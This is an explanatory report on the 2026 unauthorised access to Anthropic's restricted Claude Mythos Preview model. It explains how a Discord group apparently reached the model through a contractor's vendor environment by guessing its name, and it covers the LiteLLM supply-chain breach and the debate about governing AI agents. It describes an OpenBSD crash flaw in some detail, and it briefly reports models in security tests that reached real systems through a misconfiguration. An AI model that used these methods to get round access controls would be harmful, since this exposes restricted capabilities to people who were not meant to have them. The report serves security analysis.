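# The Anthropic Mythos leak and how companies govern their AI

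## Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbot. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to offer it to the public because, the company said, it was too good at breaking into software. Selected organisations received it for defensive work. That same day, members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using it without permission through a contractor's computer systems. By July, commentators were citing the episode as a warning to every company that uses AI. How much of a warning it is depends on details that the commentary often leaves unclear, including what the model was and who was supposed to have it.

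### What the model could do

All sizable software contains mistakes. Some of these are vulnerabilities, which allow an outsider to crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. A working method for doing so is called an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. According to Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to identify thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

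*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported a flaw and demonstrated it or said it had found nothing. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy sorted the serious reports from the trivial ones.

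Their oldest find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Computers on the internet number the bytes they send each other so that the receiver can report which have arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported an extension that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless, but an acknowledgement that closed the only gap on the list and also opened a new one would make the code write to an invalid address and crash the machine. This required the range to start at or below the start of the gap and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. That would be impossible with ordinary numbers, but these are 32-bit integers, which wrap round, and OpenBSD compared two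 of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. Anyone able to connect to the machine could therefore crash it by choosing a start about 2³¹ away from the real data, which made both subtractions overflow and both comparisons come out true.

A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues give that figure little weight because nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

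Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had one by morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working unsupervised, which is a reason to expect other developers' models to gain it in time.

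Most of these figures are Anthropic's own, and in April outsiders could check few of them. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint that will let anyone confirm later that the company had the documents it described. Professional reviewers hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

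The Firefox evidence is better because it comes from Mozilla, which makes the browser. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a post in which Mozilla wrote that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. The same collaboration, using Opus 4.6, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. As The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* noted, Mozilla also said it had seen no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found. On this evidence, the model's advantage lay in speed and quantity. That is enough to worry defenders, who have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one that works.

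### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the model's release to give the people who maintain important software a head start over attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect tools of this kind to favour defenders eventually, as earlier automated bug-finding programs did, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they ship their code. In the short term, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

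The head-start programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Seven are large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom) and two are security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security. Of the $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

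Much of the reporting simplified this to "40 companies". Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of a small group of 40 that included Microsoft, Apple and Google, but those three were launch partners, separate from the 40 or so other recipients. Tech Brew (2026) was more accurate in describing "some 40-plus tech firms and other institutions", since not every recipient was a company. Anthropic later put the number of initial partners at roughly 50 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and on 2 June it announced about 150 more.

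Neither number is a good guide to how many people could reach the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the participating companies probably had access. This is an outsider's guess, but thousands is plausible for companies of that size.

### What came after Mythos Preview

The public waited two months for a model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to those who already had Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen each request, and a weaker model answers those that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity screen for Mythos 5, which it judged comparable to Mythos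 Preview or somewhat stronger. The price of Mythos 5 is less than half that of Mythos Preview.

The line has moved quickly since, apart from a withdrawal in June that *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes to government directives. Version 5.1 of both models followed at the start of September, as *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported. Version 5.2 came on 9 November. It keeps the same division, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), with Fable available to all users and Mythos only to organisations that apply and pass a check. These versions remain the newest in early December because Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026)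 reported.

The model that the Discord group reached in April is now three releases old, and its skills are no longer confined to the restricted line. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% on one test of hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Screening is now the main barrier between the public and such abilities.

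### Two different "Mythos leaks"

The phrase "the Mythos leak" refers to at least two events, which have little in common except the name of the model.

The first exposure became public on 26 March 2026, when the magazine Fortune revealed that anyone with some technical knowledge could read unpublished files from Anthropic's website. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, put the number at close to 3,000 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The files were in the content management system, the software Anthropic uses to publish its web pages. That system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and nobody had marked these. Anyone could request them from the system without a login.

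Many of the exposed files were discarded banners and logos. Others described an invitation-only retreat for the heads of large European companies, and one image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The file that made the news was a draft blog post, covered in a companion article, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). In the draft, Anthropic named the model Claude Mythos, called it the most powerful it had ever developed, and warned of models able to exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic closed off the files after Fortune contacted it. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the company's AI tools had played no part and that the files did not involve customer data or core infrastructure. The public learned of Mythos twelve days early, but the leak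 gave nobody access to the model.

(A packaging mistake days later published the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026), and that too sometimes gets counted among the leaks.)

In the Mythos access, by contrast, outsiders ran the model itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. According to The Standard's summary of the Bloomberg report, *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, they had not used it for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said that it was investigating possible access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained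 access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

The July warnings concern this second event. The title of Stone's opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar, *Anthropic's Mythos leak hands enterprises a timely warning*, refers to a "leak", but the opening sentence is about the Discord group and the vendor environment. That sentence also dates the access to the model's "public release", although there was only an announcement. Another TechRadar piece from that month, *Mythos shows why AI governance must catch up* (Marcus, 2026), argues that AI now uncovers risks faster than organisations respond to them. That argument does not depend on anyone having gained unauthorised access.

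### A company with an invoice agent

Advice to companies on governing AI relies on a few terms that are easier to understand with an example. A hypothetical wholesaler receives several hundred supplier invoices a week. Clerks used to read each one, compare it with the order, and enter a payment. Now an AI model does this, and a finance clerk releases the payments at the end of the day.

On its own, the model can only produce text. To do the clerks' work, it needs connections to the company's mailbox, supplier list and accounting system, and software to operate them. Nolan calls this software a "harness", which instructs the model in how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. The model reads an invoice and writes a request to look up the supplier. The harness performs the look-up and returns the result, the model writes its next request, and this continues until there is a draft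 payment in the accounting system. A model connected in this way, so that its output turns into actions, is an AI agent. A mistake by the invoice agent may therefore be a payment made out to a swindler who sent a convincing PDF, rather than just a wrong sentence in a chatbot's reply.

The mailbox and the accounting system each require a credential as proof of who is making a request. A credential can be a password, a digital key, or a token (a string of characters that a system issues and later recognises). The invoice agent holds one for every system it uses. Most credentials work for anyone who has them. If someone steals a copy of the agent's accounting key, they can do everything in the accounts that the agent can do, and the accounting system will record their actions as the agent's.

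Our wholesaler hired an outside firm to help set up and test the agent. It gave the firm's staff accounts on a group of computers, called a vendor environment, where they can run the agent and see sample invoices. This environment is as much a part of the wholesaler's defences as the front office, but the people using it work for the outside firm, which decides whom to hire and may be slow to tell the wholesaler when someone leaves. In April, Anthropic was in the same position, with contractors who reached its models through a vendor environment.

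AI governance is the set of rules, assigned responsibilities and technical controls by which an organisation decides what its AI may do and checks what it did. For the wholesaler, it might include a rule that the agent prepares payments but never releases them, a named manager responsible for the agent, and a setting in the accounting system that rejects any attempt by the agent to release money. The setting enforces the rule, which would otherwise depend on the model following its instructions every time and on nobody else getting the key.

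Anthropic had to keep people away from a model. The wholesaler has to keep people away from its agent, and it must also protect its money and records from the agent itself, which may make a mistake or follow instructions hidden in an invoice while using valid credentials. A control that addresses one of these risks may do nothing about the other.

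## How outsiders got access to Mythos Preview

Nearly everything known about how the Discord group reached Mythos Preview comes from Bloomberg's article of 21 April, which relied almost entirely on one person for its description of the method. Bloomberg withheld the name because the person feared reprisal. The article's wording suggests that this person was also the contractor whose access the group used. If so, the only witness took part and had good reason to make the method sound harmless. The account is still detailed enough to reconstruct the method, and nothing Anthropic said in April contradicts it.

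### The contractor and the guess

The members of the group look for information about unreleased AI models. They do this partly with bots, which, according to Bloomberg, search sites such as GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for details that Anthropic and other developers have left in public view. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The company that provided the work had also given this person permission to use those models and the software for testing them. Bloomberg did not name the company, citing security reasons.

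Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that a small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop its models, and that the group got in through the computer system reserved for them. This arrangement is not unusual. Developers want their models evaluated before release, so a vendor system is a natural place to find unreleased ones. Mythos Preview must have been accessible through the system on launch day, because the group was already using it.

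The contractor still had to find the model. A program that uses an AI model over the internet sends a message to an address, with a credential and usually the model's name. Bloomberg's source said the group made "an educated guess about the model's online location" based on the format Anthropic had used for its other models. Suppose a company's models sit at addresses ending in "alpha-1-preview" and "beta-2-preview", and the company announces a new one called Gamma. There are only a few likely addresses to try, and a wrong guess normally just produces an error message. Anthropic had already made the model's name public, since the March exposure revealed the name Claude Mythos and the announcement gave it in full.

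Other accounts differ over what the group guessed. The Next Web wrote that it was the model's URL, or web address. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, as saying that the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Bloomberg's phrase would fit either account. The difference matters little in practice, since in both versions the group changed a few characters in an ordinary request, the vendor environment let it through, and Mythos Preview answered.

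### Authorisation

Before granting a request, a system that guards something valuable has to check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to have what they are asking for (authorisation). A password only authenticates the person, so the system still has to check that they are authorised.

In a break-in, an attacker defeats or bypasses these checks, for example with a stolen password or an exploit for a software flaw. According to Bloomberg, nobody did this, and the contractor had genuine permission to be in the environment. Authorisation failed because either nobody had set up a separate permission for Mythos Preview or the system did not enforce it.

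The wholesaler with the invoice agent could easily make the same mistake if it later put a payroll agent on the computers that the outside firm's testers use and relied on the testers not knowing about it. A tester who had noticed that the first agent's address ends in "invoice-agent" could try "payroll-agent" and read the staff's salaries. The tester wouldn't need to steal a password or exploit a bug in the login page, because the computers would check only that the account was real.

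Web developers call this type of flaw an "insecure direct object reference". In the textbook case, a customer changes the number at the end of a web address and sees another customer's bill. This is why IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) could describe the group's techniques as ordinary and well known. The usual fix is to check whether a user has permission to access each model.

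Underhill's advice to companies includes making such addresses impossible to predict. This would have slowed the group down, but it relies on keeping the model's name secret, which is hard. Everyone with a legitimate use for the model has to know its name and will write it into programs, some of which end up on GitHub, where this group's bots were already looking.

It is less clear whose check was missing. The Next Web blamed a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor that held access credentials, and called the episode a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. That explanation assumes the vendor ran the environment. Daily Sabah described a system reserved for Anthropic's vendors, which Anthropic could equally have run itself, in which case the missing check was Anthropic's own. The company's phrase "our third-party vendor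 environments" does not settle who ran it. Even if the vendor was at fault, Anthropic had decided that this model needed special protection, and someone there had to decide which vendor environments could reach it.

It is also unclear how the rest of the group got in. Bloomberg described a handful of users, only one of whom, the contractor, is known to have had permission to use Anthropic's models. The contractor may have typed in requests for the others or lent them a login. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the users got in with the contractor's "credentials", which suggests a shared login, but Bloomberg's word was "access". If the contractor lent out a login, authentication failed as well, because the system would have treated several people as one user. A permission check on Mythos Preview would still have stopped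 them all if the contractor was not on the list of permitted users, but not if the contractor was on it and shared the login.

### The Mercor breach

According to Bloomberg's source, a data breach at Mercor had exposed the naming format. Mercor is a startup that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers. The breach resulted from a supply-chain attack that began with a security tool. In this kind of attack, attackers tamper with software to reach the organisations that use it.

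Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version, so it can often reach the credentials they use to publish their work. On 19 March 2026, attackers who had kept some access from an earlier intrusion replaced versions of Trivy with ones that stole any credentials they found.

LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface, ran Trivy as part of its build process. The attackers got the token for publishing LiteLLM, and on 24 March they released two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the machines that installed them. These versions were available for a few hours at most, but LiteLLM is very popular, and many systems download the newest version automatically.

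Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. It said it had acted to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to hold about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. When it acknowledged the incident, Mercor did not confirm that figure and would not say whether the incident was connected with Lapsus$.

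The only evidence for the final step, from the stolen data to Mythos Preview, is the account of Bloomberg's source. Bloomberg named Mercor as the origin of the naming format but withheld the name of the company that had hired the contractor, so there is no basis for assuming that the two companies are the same.

The Mercor breach may not have mattered much in the end, because the group might well have made the same guess without it. The contractor already had permission to use several Anthropic models, and someone who uses a model can generally see its name. The group's bots were also gathering similar details from public sites. Each company in the chain from the poisoned vulnerability scanner to the restricted AI model did lose control of something, and the whole sequence took under three weeks. But the guess would have been useless without the contractor's permission.

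### Two weeks of use

The group used Mythos Preview regularly from 7 April until at least 21 April, when Bloomberg's article appeared. Two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. There is only weak evidence of when that access ended. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a short summary of a June article in The Verge, mentions that the group had the model for two weeks before being cut off.

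Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc with them. Its members had given Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites. They had sent it no prompts about cybersecurity because, the source said, they were trying to avoid detection by Anthropic. They evidently knew that they were not supposed to have access, and expected the company to watch more closely for dangerous requests than for unfamiliar users. If nobody at Anthropic noticed them for two weeks, that expectation was correct. A request for a simple website is harmless in itself, so the warning sign would have been in the access logs, which would show who was making it.

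The source also claimed that the group had "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". This claim received much less attention than the access to Mythos but may matter more. Access to several unreleased models would suggest that the environment had no separate permissions for them and that anyone with an account could use any model whose name they knew, whereas access to just one could be a launch-day oversight. Anthropic's April statements addressed only Mythos Preview.

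The reports describe people using the model remotely, and none suggests that anyone copied it. This limits the damage, because someone using the model through a vendor's environment loses access when the account is closed, while someone with a copy of the model's files can run it indefinitely, beyond the developer's control.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic first said that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" and had no evidence that the activity had spread. It added little to this statement later. On 22 April it confirmed the investigation to CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) and repeated that it had detected nothing outside the vendor environment.

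These assurances that nothing spread are compatible with everything the source described, including the claim about other models. The group could get what it wanted from the vendor environment, so it had no need to go on into Anthropic's own computers. That would be a natural worry if the group had broken into a vendor's computers, but Bloomberg's account gives little reason for it.

The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how broadly the group had used the system, for how long, or whether anyone had found vulnerabilities with it. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since. Judging by title, its closest report is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, but that covers four incidents in which Claude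 models undergoing security tests got into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. For that report Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected. There is no comparable public account of who used Mythos Preview in April and what they did with it.

### How far the evidence goes

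Bloomberg viewed documentation, and the group supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview that day, and Anthropic's decision to investigate a vendor environment is consistent with that. It cannot show how the group first got access or what it had done in the preceding two weeks. The source's testimony is the only evidence Bloomberg described publicly for the contractor's role, the guess, the link to Mercor, the harmless prompts and the other models.

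Dozens of outlets ran the story within days, but most of them summarised Bloomberg's reporting and added the same Anthropic statement. Some also added details that Bloomberg had not reported, such as "shared API keys". A shared key could explain how several people used one person's access, but this is a guess. Botcrawl's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Fell Into the Wrong Hands* discussed screenshots said to show Anthropic's internal dashboards, with a caution that they might be fake. These are different from the screenshots that Bloomberg received.

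Some additions made Anthropic look better. Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens told Information Security Buzz that Anthropic had "detected the breach and contained it" to the vendor's environment. Anthropic claimed neither. It said it was investigating a report, which sounds as if it had learned of the problem from a journalist, and that it had found no evidence of spread, which is a weaker claim than containment. Sarkar also called the method impersonation. That could be true of the other members if they used the contractor's login, but the contractor was not impersonating anyone.

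The same article reported that the group had apparently tried many times since the model's debut before getting in. This is hard to reconcile with access on the first day, unless all the attempts took place within a few hours. That is possible, since names can be guessed quickly, but the article gives no source for it.

### What security experts made of it

Most of the specialists who commented in April did so within two days of Bloomberg's article and knew no more than its readers. They largely agreed about what had gone wrong. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, told Information Security Buzz that it looked like "a boundary failure between trusted environments" rather than a compromise of Anthropic's core systems. Heath Renfrow of Fenix24 compared it to ransomware attacks, in which criminals get in wherever governance is weakest, and said the group's good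 intentions were irrelevant because the developer had lost control either way. That is a fair judgement of Anthropic's security, but intentions do affect how much harm followed, and the group's account of itself is reassuring on that point, if true.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the access had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He recommended deception, which means placing decoys inside a system to expose any intruder who touches them. Acalvio sells this technology, so he has a commercial interest in the advice, but it suits this case fairly well. Someone who finds models by guessing their names will eventually try a name that no legitimate user has any reason to enter. Sarkar recommended micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small, isolated compartments. That would have helped only if Mythos Preview had been in a different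 compartment from the models the contractor was supposed to test.

There was less agreement about the danger. John Gallagher of Viakoo compared not knowing who had Mythos Preview to the uncontrolled distribution of enriched uranium. He was most worried about operators of industrial equipment and connected devices, because attackers who knew which organisations had early access would look for targets elsewhere. He also found it odd that access to such a sensitive model could go unnoticed, and thought the exposure was probably not significant because there had been no public notification. The lack of notification is weak evidence, since companies are often slow to tell the public about a breach and cannot do so before they know about it.

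Nicole Carignan of Darktrace doubted that restricting access to this one model would make much difference, because attackers "need a system with sufficient capability" and could get one in other ways, such as by combining several weaker models. Later events supported Carignan's main point. By November Anthropic was selling the public a model that, without its safeguards, outscored a newer Mythos on one hacking test. The uranium comparison suits a material that stays scarce for decades, whereas Project Glasswing was meant to provide a head start of some months. Even so, a leak on the first day is about the worst thing that can happen to such a plan. As far as the public record shows, it was luck that the people who got in wanted to build websites.

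Tim Mackey of Black Duck blamed the publicity. He said Anthropic had in effect set hackers a challenge by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to release, like the "capture the flag" contests in which they compete to break into a prepared system. His explanation is at least consistent with what is known of the group, which existed to find unreleased models and had just heard about an especially desirable one.

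### Was a leak "bound to happen"?

David Lindner of Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. But the forum had a member with valid access, so its success shows only that a foreign intelligence service could have done the same by recruiting or hacking a contractor, not that one did.

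On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that one reason was a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That report also relies on a single unnamed person. The administration's willingness to act on the suspicion lends it some weight, but doesn't establish whether the access happened or, if so, how.

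Lindner's other conclusion was that a leak "was bound to happen", and that it became likelier with every addition to the "elite group" that had the model. This can be tested with a little arithmetic. Suppose that *n* people have access and that each has the same small chance *p* of letting an outsider in, whether on purpose or through carelessness. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*. If they all act independently, everybody keeps it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is therefore

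1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 3,000 people and a chance of 1 in 1,000 each, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%, and Lindner is right for practical purposes. At 1 in 10,000 each, it falls to about 26%, and it reaches 50% at roughly 1 in 4,300. These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has published the number of people with access and nobody knows *p*, which also increases with the length of time considered. But the formula does show that a large group is safe only if each member is very unlikely to leak. To keep the overall risk for 3,000 people below 5%, each person's chance would have to be below about 1 in 58,000.

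The assumption that lapses are independent is also doubtful. People at the same company use the same login system and receive the same training, so their lapses tend to occur together. For a given *p*, this makes at least one leak less likely than the formula implies, because the lapses are concentrated in fewer companies, although each of those companies then fails more badly. Mackey's point about publicity works in the other direction, because an announcement that turns a model into a trophy raises *p* for everyone at once.

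A more basic objection is that the calculation describes a different leak. Lindner was counting people at the companies Anthropic had chosen to give the model to. According to Bloomberg, the person who let the Discord group in was an evaluator who worked for a contractor and had to guess where the model was. Halving the number of Glasswing partners would not have made that guess any less likely to work. The risk from this route depended on how many people had an account in an environment from which Mythos Preview could be reached, because each of them effectively had access to the model, whether or not Anthropic had chosen to give it to them.

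## What the July 2026 warnings said, and the evidence for them

On 9 July 2026, eleven weeks after Bloomberg's report, TechRadar published the opinion piece in which Rob Stone turned the Mythos access into a warning for other companies. Stone begins much as Lindner did, with the idea that so widely shared a model was bound to leak sooner or later, and then claims that Anthropic "is not an outlier". The argument runs roughly like this:

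1. The conditions that let the Discord group in are structural. They lie in vendor access, identity controls and contractual oversight.
2. Most large companies have built their AI deployments on the same foundations. Their agents already work in live systems and across contractors' networks, often without anyone having mapped what the agents may see and do.
3. Only one company in five has a mature way of governing autonomous agents.
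4. Companies therefore need four controls, and need them before the next breach.

The first of the four controls, access control and least privilege, limits what an agent can reach. The second, auditability, means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct what the agent did and why. The third, human-in-the-loop and fail-safe controls, sets points at which a person must approve an action or can stop and reverse it. The fourth, supplier and model provenance, means documenting where models come from, with contracts to match.

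Stone is the general manager for intelligent automation and analytics at SS&C Blue Prism, which sells automation software to large companies. TechRadar published the piece as contributed opinion, with a notice that the views are the author's own. Stone argues that good governance lets companies automate faster, and a seller of automation gains if customers believe that. Stone also claims, without a source, that adding controls late consistently costs more than building them in from the start. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the premises.

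The text also seems older than its publication date. Stone writes that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, is engaging with Anthropic "this month", which suggests that he wrote it in May. Stone takes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as proof that "capability outpaces governance". That argument was a little out of date by July, because the public already had a screened model of the same class.

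### Other lessons from the same model

Other commentators had drawn different lessons. Three days after Bloomberg's article, *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) used the Discord group to introduce a worry about speed. Schappert argued that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that the time defenders have to install a fix has shrunk from days to a few hours. (The piece also dates the model's debut to February, two months too early.) If hobbyists could get in, criminals might be next. The speed at which such models find flaws is a separate problem from the poor security around Mythos Preview, and it would exist even if nobody had ever got in without permission.

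Richard Marcus, the chief information security officer of Optro, makes only the second argument. In the TechRadar piece of 2 July, Marcus reasons that once AI finds more weaknesses than a company can handle, the bottleneck moves from detecting them to deciding which ones matter, and then to fixing them. Security staff can't make those decisions alone, because leaving a flaw open for a month to avoid stopping the warehouse is a business decision that someone in the business has to take responsibility for. Marcus adds that "unknown risk is still accepted risk", which stretches the word "accepted", since nobody can agree to a risk they have never heard of. The point is more convincing for flaws that a scan has already listed, because a company that leaves those unfixed has chosen to do so.

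In *Claude Mythos*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Crespo praises Anthropic's restraint. Crespo compares the restricted release to nuclear power and aviation, where safety has to be in place before anyone deploys the technology, and contrasts it with the usual practice of releasing software first and reacting later. But aviation depends on regulators who are independent of the manufacturer, whereas Anthropic decided for itself how dangerous its model was and who should have it. Crespo partly concedes this by demanding mandatory independent validation. Crespo also credits the company with controlling exposure "from the outset", but the Discord group gained access right at the start.

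Computer Weekly's *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems* is more sceptical about the fuss and treats Mythos as "an accelerant" for problems that organisations already had, such as old systems, exposed services and slow patching. Attackers don't need new methods if AI helps them combine known weaknesses faster than defenders respond. Finding flaws does not make an organisation resilient if it lacks the staff to fix them, because the backlog only grows. The article also recommends that organisations know who is using advanced models, for what purpose, with what data and under which controls, which is more directly relevant to the Mythos access than anything in Marcus.

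### Are flaws found faster than people fix them?

Marcus gives no figures for this. The only statistics in the piece are about employees using AI carelessly, which is a different problem, and Marcus attributes them only to "recent data". Project Glasswing has since produced better evidence.

After an AI model identifies a possible flaw in a program, a person checks that it is real. Anthropic then reports it to the maintainers, who are often volunteers if the program is open source. They write and release a patch, but users are safer only once they install it.

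The queue begins at Anthropic, where Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November, according to the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" what its models find.

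Reported flaws then wait in a second queue for maintainers to patch them. A message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087, of which 629 had patches. The share with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, reports increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three.

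Part of that gap is only delay, since a maintainer can hardly have patched a flaw reported last week. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about three-fifths of the reports made by then would still be open more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

Most press coverage used a lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, put the number of fixes at 217, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compared that with the 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traced the lower number to a ledger that Anthropic also keeps, which has an entry for each flaw it has reported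 or plans to report. In that ledger, 217 entries have the status "fixed". The 629 figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch since it was reported, whether or not they replied to the report, so it is the right number for judging whether repairs are keeping up.

Garrity's most damaging charge is that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in the queue. Garrity inferred this from the number of duplicates in the ledger, which rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. But the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A flaw that somebody else had already reported would normally be listed as "withdrawn", and only 419 findings had that label, for all reasons combined. The rise in duplicates therefore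 shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once.

A low rate of repair would also matter less if many of the reports were wrong. Anthropic's external reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but they examined only a sixth of all candidates, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that independent check. Some maintainers had asked for everything in bulk. According to VulnCheck, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. This is only one project, but somebody there had to read all 34 reports, which supports Marcus's account of where the work goes.

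So far there is little sign that attackers have benefited from the backlog. Garrity found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, and evidence that attackers had used two of them. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed data for the first half of the year, which showed many more recorded flaws but no growth in the number that attackers exploited. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities. Its count also can only include attacks that somebody noticed. In May, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that criminals were already fast and that most threats still didn't rely on AI.

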